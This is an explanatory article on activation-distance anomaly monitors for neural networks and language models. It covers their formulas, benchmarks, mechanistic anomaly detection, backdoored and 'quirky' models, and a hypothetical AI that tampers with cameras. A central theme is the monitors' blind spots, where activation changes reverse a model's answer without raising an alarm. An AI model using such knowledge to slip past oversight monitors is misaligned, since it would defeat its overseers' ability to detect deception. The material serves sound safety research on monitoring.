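# Activation-distance monitors and changes that do not affect a model's output

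## What is an activation-distance monitor?

An activation-distance monitor is a detector that compares a trained neural network's internal state on each new input with a record of its states on trusted inputs, and raises an alarm when the new state is too far from that record. Machine-learning researchers developed such monitors largely for image classifiers, to catch pictures of things the classifier has no label for. AI safety researchers have since tried them on language models, hoping to catch answers that look ordinary but are produced in an unusual way. The monitors are attractive in both settings because the people who build them need only examples of normal operation and do not have to guess in advance what will go wrong.

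### Layers, activations and logits

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) from the layer before it, combines those numbers using weights fixed during training, and passes a new vector to the next layer. The vector a layer computes for one input is that layer's activation. We can picture an activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the vector. This space has hundreds of dimensions for a small image classifier and thousands for a large language model. A direction in it is a particular pattern of change across the numbers.

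The last layer of a classifier produces one number per label, called a logit, and the classifier predicts the label with the highest logit. Monitors for classifiers often use the penultimate layer, from which the network computes the logits.

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and hold one vector for each token position. Each layer computes an update and adds it to that vector. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one for each token in its vocabulary, which determine the probability of each possible next token. The answer to a yes-or-no question therefore depends on the difference between the logits for "yes" and "no". A monitor on a language model usually uses the residual-stream vector at one layer and one token position as its activation.

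### Building the monitor

Building the monitor starts with a trusted set, which contains inputs on which the operators assume the model behaves normally. For an image classifier, this is usually the training data. For a language model, it might be a batch of questions whose answers somebody has checked. The operators run these inputs through the network and record the activations at one or more layers. If the trusted set includes an abnormal case, that case becomes part of what counts as normal, and the later steps do little to correct the error.

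Next they fit a description to the recorded activations. The crudest description is the average, $\mu$. The score of a new activation $h$ is then its ordinary straight-line distance from that average, the Euclidean distance:

$$d_E(h)=\lVert h-\mu\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\mu_i)^2}$$

This treats all directions alike, although trusted activations usually spread widely along some directions and hardly at all along others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for the spread. It uses the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a table of how much each coordinate varies over the trusted set and how much each pair of coordinates varies together:

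$$d_M(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, and trusted activations have a standard deviation of 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second. A new activation 5 units from the trusted mean along the first coordinate has a Euclidean distance of 5 and a Mahalanobis distance of 0.5. Another activation, 0.5 units from the mean along the second coordinate, has a Euclidean distance of 0.5 and a Mahalanobis distance of 5. The two formulas therefore rank these activations in opposite order. Both measure only how far an activation is from the trusted ones, not how much that difference changes the network's output.

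*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) brought the Mahalanobis distance to deep image classifiers. At each layer, its method fits a mean for each class of image and one covariance matrix shared by all classes. For a new image, it finds the nearest class mean, changes the image slightly to reduce that distance, and measures the distance to the nearest mean again. It then combines the layers' scores using weights from a logistic regression.

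A mean and a covariance matrix describe the data well when the activations form a roughly Gaussian cloud. They may not. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on the penultimate activations of an image classifier and found that the activations within each class departed from a normal distribution. They also point out that inverting $\Sigma$ can be numerically unstable. (If the trusted set has fewer examples than the activation has dimensions, $\Sigma$ has no inverse at all, and the builder must drop some directions or adjust the matrix.) Their alternative keeps every trusted activation and fits no shape. It first rescales each activation to length one, $z=h/\lVert h\rVert$, and then scores a new input by the distance to its $k$-th closest trusted neighbour:

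$$r_k(z^*)=\lVert z^*-z_{(k)}\rVert$$

where $z_{(1)}, z_{(2)},\dots$ are the trusted activations in order of increasing distance from $z^*$. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, they used $k=50$. The rescaling has a price. Two activations that point the same way and differ only in length become the same point, so this version cannot register a change in length alone.

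The local outlier factor also uses neighbours, but it accounts for trusted data being denser in some regions than in others. It compares the density of trusted activations around the new point with the density around that point's neighbours. A score near 1 means the densities are similar, while a high score means the density is lower around the new point. A distance that is normal where the data are sparse can therefore produce a high score next to a tight cluster.

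The last step is to choose a threshold above which a score triggers an alarm. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes the usual method for the nearest-neighbour score: compute the score of each of the $n$ reference examples, sort the scores in ascending order, pick a tolerable error rate $\alpha$, and take the score at position $n(1-\alpha)$. With 10,000 examples and $\alpha=0.05$, that is the 9,500th score. This method requires no anomalous examples, but the 5% error rate carries over to deployment only if normal inputs there resemble the reference examples. Even then, if one input in 10,000 is anomalous, the monitor raises about 500 false alarms for each anomaly present.

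### Monitors that check ranges

Two methods from March 2026 replace the distance from a centre with a set of intervals. One of them, *RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026), records the range of values that each neuron (each single coordinate of an activation) takes on clean data. It can trim a small fraction, for instance 1%, from both ends in case the data are not entirely clean. The anomaly score of a new input is the number of neurons outside their ranges, and an operator might set the alarm at, say, 10% of the neurons. The check adds little to the computation the network already performs. On twelve tabular datasets, it took about 2 milliseconds on average, compared with 3.7 for the fastest competing detector.

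The intervals for all the neurons together define a box. A single box around all the trusted data can include a lot of empty space, because two neurons may each stay within range while taking a combination of values that no trusted input produced. To address this, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, sort the training images of each class into clusters and fit a separate box to each cluster. Earlier box monitors could only accept or reject an input, but this method gives it a score, which is either the number of limits violated or the total amount by which the activations exceed them. A new image is compared with the boxes for the class the network predicts and gets the score from the box it violates least.

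Activation ranges come from the model that the application uses, and Hinkamp and colleagues argue that they therefore naturally align with the application's goals. But the monitor's score counts every neuron equally, whether or not the model's output depends on it.

### One input or many

The procedure so far checks one input at a time. A drift monitor instead scores a whole batch to test whether recent inputs, such as this week's, still follow the same distribution as the trusted ones. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* mentions one such score, the Henze-Penrose divergence, which measures how well separated two sets of activations are.

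A single-input monitor and a batch-average monitor can disagree even when both work correctly. Suppose a coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 on trusted data, and every new activation shifts by 0.2 along it. No single input looks unusual, but the average of 1,000 inputs has a standard error of only about 0.03, so the batch monitor detects a shift of about six standard errors. Now suppose 999 inputs are ordinary and one lies 10 units away. The single-input monitor flags that input, but the batch average moves by only 0.01, which is well within the noise.

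### How researchers grade a monitor

The usual metric is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs flagged at each threshold. The area under it is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input. If three anomalies score 9, 6 and 3 and three normal inputs score 5, 2 and 1, the anomaly scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Some papers score normality instead of strangeness and define the AUROC as the probability that the normal input scores higher, which gives the same number.

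The AUROC depends only on the ranking, so researchers can compute it without choosing a threshold. Anyone who deploys a monitor still has to choose one.

The second common metric, the false positive rate (FPR) at 95%, comes from research on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are inputs from a different distribution than the training data. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) gives the common definition, in which the "positive" class is the normal data, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts as normal. Researchers set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of normal inputs, then measure the share of OOD inputs it also accepts. An FPR at 95% of 30% means that the detector accepted 30% of the OOD inputs. The name is misleading because most people would call this a miss rate. The false alarm rate in the everyday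 sense is the share of normal inputs that the detector rejects, which the threshold fixes at 5%.

Papers use "false positive" in different ways, so readers need to check each paper's definition. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a standard benchmark for OOD detection, treats OOD inputs as the positive class, so a false positive is a normal input that the detector flags. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, also treats OOD inputs as positive, but it sets the threshold where the detector classifies 95% of the normal data correctly. Taken literally, this would give every method a false positive rate of 5%, so the rate it reports is presumably the miss rate. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey, defines the false positive rate as the proportion of OOD samples that pass for normal, but then relates it to a model's propensity for "false alarms".

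In results from Sun and colleagues, the error rate depended heavily on the choice of distance. On a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 in the standard way, the average FPR at 95% over five foreign datasets was 29.2% for the nearest-neighbour score and 37.9% for the Mahalanobis distance. Which one did better varied by dataset. The Mahalanobis distance let through only 9.2% of photographs of house numbers, against 28.0% for nearest neighbours, but 83.5% of photographs of scenes and places, against 47.8%.

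Which layers work best depends on how much the inputs differ from the training data. Researchers call OOD inputs that resemble the training data near-OOD and other OOD inputs far-OOD. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues count other small photographs of objects as near, and handwritten digits and textures as far. A blurred picture of a dog is neither, since its correct label is still "dog". Yahiaoui and colleagues began with the penultimate layer of a CIFAR-100 classifier. Adding features from four earlier layers raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.90 on far-OOD images but lowered it from 0.80 to 0.76 on near-OOD ones.

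### Mechanistic anomaly detection

All these grades measure whether a monitor can distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, but some safety researchers want it to catch outputs that the model produces through an unusual internal process.

The standard example comes from *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of finding out what a model internally represents as true when its output may be misleading. In the example, a diamond lies in a vault under several cameras, and an AI system predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. The system predicts an undisturbed diamond on one input because the diamond will stay where it is, and predicts identical images on another because someone will tamper with the cameras. A person who looks only at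 the predictions cannot tell the two cases apart.

ARC proposes mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), which finds the "normal reason" why the model predicts a steady diamond on a training set with no tampering, then tests whether that reason also explains the prediction on each new input. In ARC's notation, $f$ is the model together with some property of its output, such as whether the diamond appears safe, and $\mathbb{E}[f]$ is the average of $f$ over the training set. For a new input $x^*$, the test is how much of the deviation $f(x^*)-\mathbb{E}[f]$ the normal reasons explain.

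A mechanistic anomaly is defined by how the model handles an input, not by how unusual the input is. ARC notes that a model may handle an innocuous input anomalously or a strange input normally. A mechanistic anomaly also need not be harmful. In one of ARC's examples, a language model confirms that at least one of two statements is true. On the trusted examples, the reason is always that the first statement is true. On the new input, the model's answer is still correct, but it relies on a new mechanism because the reason is now the second statement.

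What counts as a "reason" remains open. ARC acknowledges that it does not yet have an adequate notion of explanation, and Erik notes in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* that there is no generally accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism. Experimenters therefore use tasks where most people would agree on what is anomalous. In Erik's outline, such a task consists of a model, a set of trusted inputs on which its behaviour is assumed to be normal, and a set of untrusted, unlabelled inputs that includes both normal and anomalous cases. Backdoors are a clean example. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, so the experimenter knows which inputs activate the anomalous mechanism.

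An activation-distance monitor measures how far a network's activations are from trusted ones. Researchers use it because they lack a theory for identifying unusual mechanisms directly. They assume that an unusual mechanism produces unusually distant activations. This assumption can fail when an unusual mechanism leaves the activations close to trusted ones, or when an ordinary mechanism produces distant ones.

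### The quirky-model test bed

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen and Belrose, 2023) introduced the experimental design behind much of the direct evidence on language models. Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned language models to answer true-or-false questions by one of two rules, depending on a name in the prompt. The model should answer correctly if the prompt mentions Alice, and apply a faulty rule specific to the subject if it mentions Bob. For arithmetic, Bob's rule accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so for 23 + 45 his answer is "true" for 78 and "false" for 68. Mallen and Belrose built twelve such datasets, on subjects from addition to the sentiment of reviews, and trained eight base models on each, which made 96 quirky models.

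The diamond example is hard because different processes can produce the same output, and this design reproduces that feature. Shown 23 + 45 = 70, Alice and Bob both correctly answer "false", but they use different rules. A monitor that flags Bob on such questions is therefore detecting something other than a wrong answer.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found that a detector could score well in this two-name set-up by checking whether the word "Alice" was absent. They replaced the pair with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names and fine-tuned two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.1, on the new data. Their trusted set contains only questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset, with the first four Alice-like names. The test set contains questions from the hardest quarter, with the last twelve names of each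 kind.

The gap between easy and hard questions imitates a practical problem, in which people can verify a model's answers to easy questions and want to rely on it for hard ones. The normal test cases therefore have harder questions than the trusted set, as well as new names. A good monitor has to let both changes pass but flag the switch to Bob's rule. In two of the datasets, the change went further than Johnston and colleagues intended. In the science dataset, the answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard test questions. The researchers kept both datasets to see how the detectors would handle such a large shift.

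To grade a detector, Johnston and colleagues compute the AUROC for telling Bob-like from Alice-like test cases. They also report it separately for the questions on which the two rules agree and those on which they differ. They distinguish two settings:

- In online detection, the builder of the monitor has only the trusted data. This corresponds to high-stakes use, where the monitor must catch the anomalous behaviour the first time it occurs. The Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, computed layer by layer, both fit this setting.
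- In offline detection, the builder also has the test inputs, without labels. One offline score first rescales the test activations by the trusted covariance and then looks for directions along which they still vary more than trusted activations do, since a hidden second group of inputs would produce just that kind of excess.

A high AUROC on this test bed does not guarantee a usable alarm. All the test cases are hard, including the normal ones, so the AUROC measures only how the monitor ranks hard questions against each other. An operator whose trusted questions are all easy would have to set the alarm threshold on those. Mallen and Belrose warn that it may then be difficult to get the monitor to pass hard questions that the model answers truthfully. In the extreme case, every Bob-like question scores above every Alice-like one, which gives a perfect AUROC of 1, but every Alice-like question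 also sets off the alarm.

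## Why can activation distance and output change disagree?

An activation-distance monitor can raise an alarm on a question even when the model answers it correctly, because the monitor and the model's later layers compute different things from the same activation. Those layers' output may depend heavily on some directions in activation space and not at all on others. For a classifier's last layer, we can work out exactly which directions have no effect.

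### Directions with no effect on a classifier's output

The last layer of an image classifier usually multiplies the penultimate activation $a$ by a matrix of weights:

$$z=Wa$$

Here $z$ is the list of logits, and $W$ has one row for each label and one column for each coordinate of the activation. If the activation moves by $d$, the logits change by $Wd$. (Most classifiers also add a constant to each logit, but this doesn't affect the change.) Any move with $Wd=0$ leaves every logit unchanged, however long the move is. These moves form the null space of $W$.

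This null space can be large. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection. Its penultimate activation has 2,048 coordinates, but the model has only 1,000 logits. Holding the logits fixed imposes at most 1,000 constraints, so at least 1,048 independent directions have no effect on any logit.

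One more direction changes the logits without changing the probabilities. A classifier converts logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same number $c$ to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by $e^c$, so the probabilities stay the same. Zöngür and colleagues identify the activation direction that does this as $W^{\dagger}\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones and $W^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$ (the nearest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has). Moving an activation any distance along this direction changes all 1,000 logits by the same amount and leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged.

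A direction is output-irrelevant if moving along it changes the output little or not at all, and output-relevant if a small move along it changes the output noticeably. Which directions are relevant depends on which output we care about. In the softmax example, the logits change but the probabilities do not.

Besides the directions that have no effect on the logits, some have very little. The singular value decomposition of $W$ ranks directions by singular value, which is the factor by which $W$ multiplies the length of a move along them. A move of length 5 along a direction with a singular value of 0.01 therefore changes the logits by a vector of length 0.05. Zöngür and colleagues call the directions with large singular values decisive and the rest insignificant.

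Zöngür and colleagues report that activations from real images vary strongly along the insignificant directions, and they use that variation to detect unfamiliar images. Without it, these directions would not affect a monitor's distances on real images.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose trusted activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the monitor raises an alarm at any distance above 3. The model answers a yes-or-no question. Its logit for "yes", measured relative to "no", is

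$$z=4a_1-2$$

and the probability of "yes" is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. At the trusted mean, $(0,0)$, the logit is −2 and the probability is 0.12, so the model answers "no".

If the activation now moves by $(0,5)$, it is 5 units from the trusted mean, so the monitor raises an alarm. The logit does not depend on $a_2$, so it is still −2 and the probability is still 0.12.

If the activation moves by $(1,0)$ instead, the distance is only 1 and the monitor does not flag the change. But the logit rises from −2 to 2, which raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.88 and reverses the answer.

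If the trusted activations are Gaussian, about 31% of them have $a_1$ above 0.5, where the model answers "yes". An activation at $(1,0)$ and the answer it produces are therefore both ordinary, and the monitor is working as intended when it does not flag them. The distance does not show whether "yes" is the wrong answer to this particular question.

### Why the Mahalanobis distance does not solve the problem

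In this example, the Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances are the same because both variances are 1. One might hope that the Mahalanobis distance would do better when the variances differ, since it does at least treat directions differently. We can check by changing the variance of $a_2$ and leaving everything else alone, including the model:

| Variance of $a_2$ | Distance of $(0,5)$, which has no effect | Distance of $(1,0)$, which reverses the answer |
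|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 (no alarm) | 1 (no alarm) |
| 1 | 5 (alarm) | 1 (no alarm) |
| 0.01 | 50 (alarm) | 1 (no alarm) |

With a variance of 25, the alarm on the ineffective move disappears, but only because trusted activations vary a lot along $a_2$. With a variance of 0.01, even a move of 0.4 along $a_2$, which the model does not use, has a distance of 4 and triggers an alarm. The monitor does not detect the reversal of the answer in any of the three rows.

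Activation distance and output change can disagree because the effect on the output depends on the model's weights, which do not appear in the distance formula. Training could in principle make activations vary most along the directions that affect the output most. But Zöngür and colleagues found that the direction in ResNet-50 that leaves the softmax unchanged overlapped with many of the directions in which training activations vary most, and particularly strongly with the single highest-variance direction. Some of the largest variation in this network's activations therefore has no effect on the predicted probabilities. The Mahalanobis distance correctly gives this variation a low weight, but it would also give a low weight to a high-variance direction that determined the answer.

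If a logit is a linear function of the activation, the Mahalanobis distance limits how far the logit can move: an activation within distance $\tau$ of the trusted mean has a logit within $\tau$ standard deviations of the logit's trusted mean. In the example, the logit has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 4, so with an alarm threshold of 3, any logit outside the range from −14 to 10 must trigger an alarm. However, that range includes near-certain answers in both directions.

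The guarantee also gets weaker as the number of dimensions grows, because ordinary activations in a high-dimensional space are already far from the mean. For Gaussian activations with 2,048 coordinates, the squared Mahalanobis distance averages 2,048 and has a standard deviation of 64. A threshold that passes 95% of trusted inputs would be about 2,150. Shifting an otherwise ordinary activation by ten standard deviations along one direction adds about 100 to its squared distance on average, which would trigger an alarm only about half the time. If the output depends on that direction, the same shift could change the output enormously.

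### Deeper layers

Many monitors use activations from earlier layers, and the rest of the network is not a single matrix multiplication. For small moves we can still approximate it by one. Let $f(h)$ be the logits that the remaining layers compute from an activation $h$. The Jacobian $J$ is the table of derivatives that gives the rate at which each logit changes with each coordinate of $h$, and for a small move $d$,

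$$f(h+d)\approx f(h)+Jd$$

In the linear case, $J$ is $W$. In a deeper layer, $J$ plays the same role but depends on $h$, so a direction can be irrelevant for one input and relevant for another.

Counting dimensions is less informative for language models than for image classifiers, because a language model usually has far more logits than activation coordinates. Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model from Alibaba, has 896 coordinates in its residual stream and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so counting dimensions doesn't guarantee that any direction leaves all the logits unchanged. But if we only care about the answer to a yes-or-no question, the output is a single number, the difference between two logits. Its Jacobian has one row, so activation changes within a subspace of at least 895 dimensions have no first-order effect on it.

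A first-order estimate can fail for large moves. Suppose the logit in the two-dimensional example were $4\max(0,a_2-3)-2$, which uses the maximum of zero and another quantity, a standard operation in neural networks. At the trusted mean, the derivative with respect to $a_2$ is zero, so the Jacobian predicts that moving along $a_2$ has no effect. This is correct for a move of 1, but a move of 5 raises the logit from −2 to 6 and the probability from 0.12 to over 0.99. A monitor that discounted $a_2$ because of the Jacobian at the mean would therefore discount a move that greatly changes the output.

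### Random perturbations in GPT-2

Several groups have measured how a language model's output responds when they alter an activation directly. They run a prompt up to some layer, add a vector to the activation there, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. These experiments test the assumption at issue here, that the size of an internal change predicts its effect on the output. They do not test any monitor's alarms, because they measure how far an activation is moved from its starting point, while a monitor measures its distance from a trusted set.

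In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) added random vectors of various lengths to the activations of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. They measured the change in the model's loss, which is low when the model assigns a high probability to the token that actually comes next. The length of the added vector correlated only weakly with the change in loss. Depending on their direction, two vectors of the same length could differ in effect by up to three orders of magnitude.

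This result does not seem to come from testing too narrow a range of vector lengths. Within each comparison, Olmo and colleagues drew lengths from a uniform distribution whose standard deviation was half its mean, so the longest vectors were roughly 14 times as long as the shortest.

They also tried an estimate that uses the gradient of the loss, which is the Jacobian of a single number. If $\delta$ is the added vector and $L$ the loss, the estimate is

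$$|\nabla L\cdot\delta|$$

This measure generally correlated with the actual change in loss better than the perturbation's length did, especially in later layers and for smaller perturbations. The result is the simplest evidence that weighting a change in activations by its effect on the output might improve on plain distance.

This evidence is limited in two ways. Loss depends only on the probability of one token, so a perturbation could rearrange the probabilities of all the others without changing the loss. Random vectors are also a poor approximation of the changes that real inputs cause. Olmo and colleagues found that from the third layer onward, the loss was more sensitive to differences between two real activations than to random directions, even those with the same covariance as real activations. Experiments with random noise may therefore overstate how much of a natural change has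 no effect on the output.

Which of two activation changes does more damage can depend on which output is measured. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compares changes in an activation's angle with changes in its length, using Pythia language models of 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For small displacements, changing the angle did up to 42.9 times as much damage to the loss as changing the length, but changing the length did more damage to accuracy on subject-verb agreement. Models with other architectures behaved differently. The nearest-neighbour monitor of Sun and colleagues rescales every activation to length one, so it would detect the changes in angle but miss the changes in length, even though the latter did more damage to subject-verb agreement in the Pythia models.

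### Activation plateaus

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel described a more systematic pattern. They fed GPT-2 ten-token snippets of web text and altered the last token's residual stream activation early in the network. To separate the effect of direction from that of length, they rotated the activation toward a random direction while keeping its length constant. They measured the effect on the output as the KL divergence between the original and altered next-token probabilities, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge.

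The output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, even though a rotation that large moves a vector by about 68% of its length. Heimersheim and Mendel call the region around a real activation where the output barely changes a plateau. When they started instead from an artificial activation, drawn at random from a normal distribution, the output began to change immediately.

The plateau seems to be specific to the regions around activations that real inputs produce. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from the components found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that breaks activations into many parts, most of which are inactive. The artificial activations did not have plateaus around them like those around real ones.

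Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked at what lies between two plateaus. They took pairs of prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in", and recorded each prompt's activation after the first layer. Call these activations $A$ and $B$. They then ran the model on the first prompt with $A$ replaced by

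$$A+\alpha(B-A)$$

for 50 values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, and measured how far the final-layer activation moved from its original position.

For dissimilar prompts, the curve was flat near $A$, jumped sharply somewhere in the middle, and was flat again near $B$. The difference between the logits of the two prompts' top predictions changed in a similar way. A step near $A$ therefore had almost no effect, while a step of the same length along the same straight line changed the model's prediction if it crossed the boundary.

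When the prompts were nearly interchangeable, as with a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the curve was close to a straight line. Janiak and colleagues take this to mean that such prompts lie in the same stable region.

Janiak and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated snippets from books, using Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training, while untrained models produced almost straight lines. If that trend continues, distance in the early layers would become a worse guide to the output as models improve. But these models are small by current standards, and Janiak and colleagues note that Google's Gemma models were an exception to the pattern.

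The layer also matters. In one of the Qwen2 models, the jump was smoother but still present when Janiak and colleagues altered the seventh layer instead of the first. A monitor on an early layer has more computation between it and the output, so activation distance and output change have more opportunity to disagree.

### Some directions leave the plateau sooner

A plateau is wider in some directions than in others. Heimersheim and Mendel originally reported that moving an activation toward another real activation changed the output sooner than moving it in a random direction. They became less confident in this after Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found problems with the random directions used for comparison and proposed a better baseline. SAE directions had more effect than the new baseline for some types of SAE and less for others.

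Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim make a stronger case in a June 2026 follow-up, *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They tested six language models, five of them with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They built directions that plausibly correspond to concepts by averaging the differences between activations on paired sentences, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then rotated 30 ordinary activations toward each direction and recorded the angle at which the activations near the end of the network had changed by more than a set amount. Gemma-2-9B, one of the six models, did have plateaus in this set-up. When they measured the effect on the output by KL divergence, the most responsive directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive.

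Their main question was what happens when a perturbation mixes two directions. They modelled the response to a perturbation $v$ as an increasing function of

$$\sum_i w_i\,|f_i\cdot v|^p$$

where each $f_i$ is a direction, $w_i$ is the model's sensitivity to it, and $p$ is an exponent to estimate. If $p=2$, the sum has the same mathematical form as a squared Mahalanobis distance, with sensitivities in place of inverse variances. A monitor's builder could then hope to match the model's response by choosing the right weights, a possibility that a later section takes up. If $p$ is greater than 2, the network responds more to a push along one of the directions than to an equal push spread across several, and no choice of weights in a Mahalanobis-style formula can reproduce that exactly.

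The average exponent was 2.42 for the concept directions in Gemma-2-9B (95% confidence interval 2.29 to 2.62) and 2.03 for random directions. The departure from $p=2$ looks real but not large. At 2.42, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be only about 6% longer than a push along either one to have the same effect. A distance with well-chosen weights could still be a decent approximation, at least for mixtures of two directions. The 70-fold variation in sensitivity is a much bigger problem for a monitor that uses unweighted distance.

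Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret the plateaus as error correction, in which the network suppresses small random disturbances while preserving meaningful ones. They acknowledge that the plateaus might have another cause, such as a general robustness learned in training. The explanation matters less for a monitor than the measurement, because under either explanation an activation can move some distance without affecting the output.

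### Rewritten questions

The experiments so far altered activations directly. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, instead changed the text, which is closer to what a deployed monitor would face. They used 500 multiple-choice exam questions and six rewrites of each, with changes such as an added red herring or a restructured sentence. Qwen3-32B answered 399 of the original questions correctly, but it got 193 (8%) of the 2,394 rewrites of those questions wrong.

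For 92 questions, some rewrites broke the answer and others left it intact. Hu and colleagues formed 625 pairs, each with one rewrite of each kind from the same question. They measured how far each rewrite moved the activation at layer 52 of 64, at the last position of the prompt. In 68% of the pairs, the rewrite that broke the answer moved the activation further, compared with 50% expected by chance. Distance is therefore informative, but in about a third of the pairs the harmless rewrite moved the activation further.

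To test whether the direction of an activation change affects the answer, Hu and colleagues took 72 failed rewrites and moved the activation at layer 54 halfway back toward its value on the original question. This restored the correct answer in 51.4% of cases. Random moves restored it in 2.78%, and random moves at right angles to the correction restored it in 1.56%. All the moves had the same length to within 0.1%, so the difference must come from direction.

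Hu and colleagues also tried to predict failures with a Jacobian-style estimate, and their results are a reason not to rely on the linear approximation. They used gradients from the middle of the network to estimate how much each rewrite would reduce the correct option's lead over its rivals. This estimate distinguished failed from successful rewrites with an AUROC of 0.683. The model's margin on the original question, meaning the gap between the logit of the correct option and that of its closest rival, gave an AUROC of 0.869 without using any information about the rewrite.

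Distance and output can also disagree because a change to the logits affects the answer only if the model was close enough to switching, as the success of the margin suggests. If the logit in the two-dimensional example were $4a_1-20$, the move $(1,0)$ would raise it by the same 4 units, but only from −20 to −16, and the model would still answer "no" with near certainty.

The poor result for gradients is compatible with the finding of Olmo and colleagues because rewrites are a harder test. Olmo and colleagues added a vector at one place, and their predictions were best when the vector was small and close to the output. A rewrite alters the activations at many token positions, and the changes must still pass through half the network. Hu and colleagues conclude only that this estimate, from one position in one middle layer, is inadequate.

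The important directions also seem to change from prompt to prompt. In a later experiment with logical-reasoning questions, Hu and colleagues presented the answer options in four different orders. Of the 32 rewrites that caused a failure in at least one order, 28 did so in only one, and none did so in all four. If the order of the options can determine whether a rewrite causes a failure, a fixed list of output-relevant directions is unlikely to work for every input.

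### Four possible cases

A change in the input can thus move the activation a long way or a short way, and it can change the output a lot or a little, in any combination. The two-dimensional example has a move for each, with the alarm threshold still at 3 and both variances at 1:

| | Small output change | Large output change |
|---|---|---|
| **Large activation change** | $(0,5)$: alarm; the probability of "yes" stays at 0.12 | $(4,0)$: alarm; the probability rises from 0.12 to almost 1 |
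| **Small activation change** | $(0,1)$: no alarm; the probability stays at 0.12 | $(1,0)$: no alarm; the probability rises from 0.12 to 0.88 |

Distance and output agree about $(4,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and disagree about $(0,5)$ and $(1,0)$. Whether the disagreements are errors depends on what the monitor is for. The alarm on $(0,5)$ is false if the monitor is meant to warn of damage to the model's answers, but it may be correct if the monitor is meant to flag unfamiliar inputs, since an input can be unfamiliar without affecting the answer. For mechanistic anomaly detection, an unchanged output does not show whether an alarm is correct, since the predictions in ARC's diamond example are the same with and without tampering.

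Similarly, not flagging $(1,0)$ is a miss if the new answer is wrong and the monitor was meant to catch wrong answers. If the question has changed and "yes" is now the right answer, not flagging it is correct.

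## Do these monitors raise false alarms on changes that leave the output unaffected?

These monitors do raise false alarms if they are supposed to warn of wrong outputs. In one set of image-classification experiments, about a third of a monitor's alarms were for pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly. But an alarm that is useless to one operator may be useful to another, so whether it counts as false depends on what the operator wants to detect.

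### Three meanings of a false alarm

An operator might call an alarm false because the model's output did not change, because the model produced the output in its normal way, or because the input was not new.

Suppose a monitor for a quirky model has a trusted set that contains only easy questions mentioning Alice. The monitor raises an alarm on a prompt that mentions Bob and asks whether 23 + 45 = 70. The model answers "false", as it would have for Alice, so the alarm is false if the monitor is meant to catch changed answers. The alarm is correct if the monitor is meant for mechanistic anomaly detection, because the model used Bob's faulty rule to reach its answer. It is also correct if the monitor is meant to catch new inputs, since no trusted question mentions Bob.

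Other prompts give other combinations. In this table, a changed answer is one that differs from the model's answer when the same question mentions Alice:

| Prompt that sets off the alarm | Monitor for changed answers | Monitor for unusual processes | Monitor for new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob, 23 + 45 = 70 | false alarm | correct | correct |
| Bob, 23 + 45 = 78 | correct | correct | correct |
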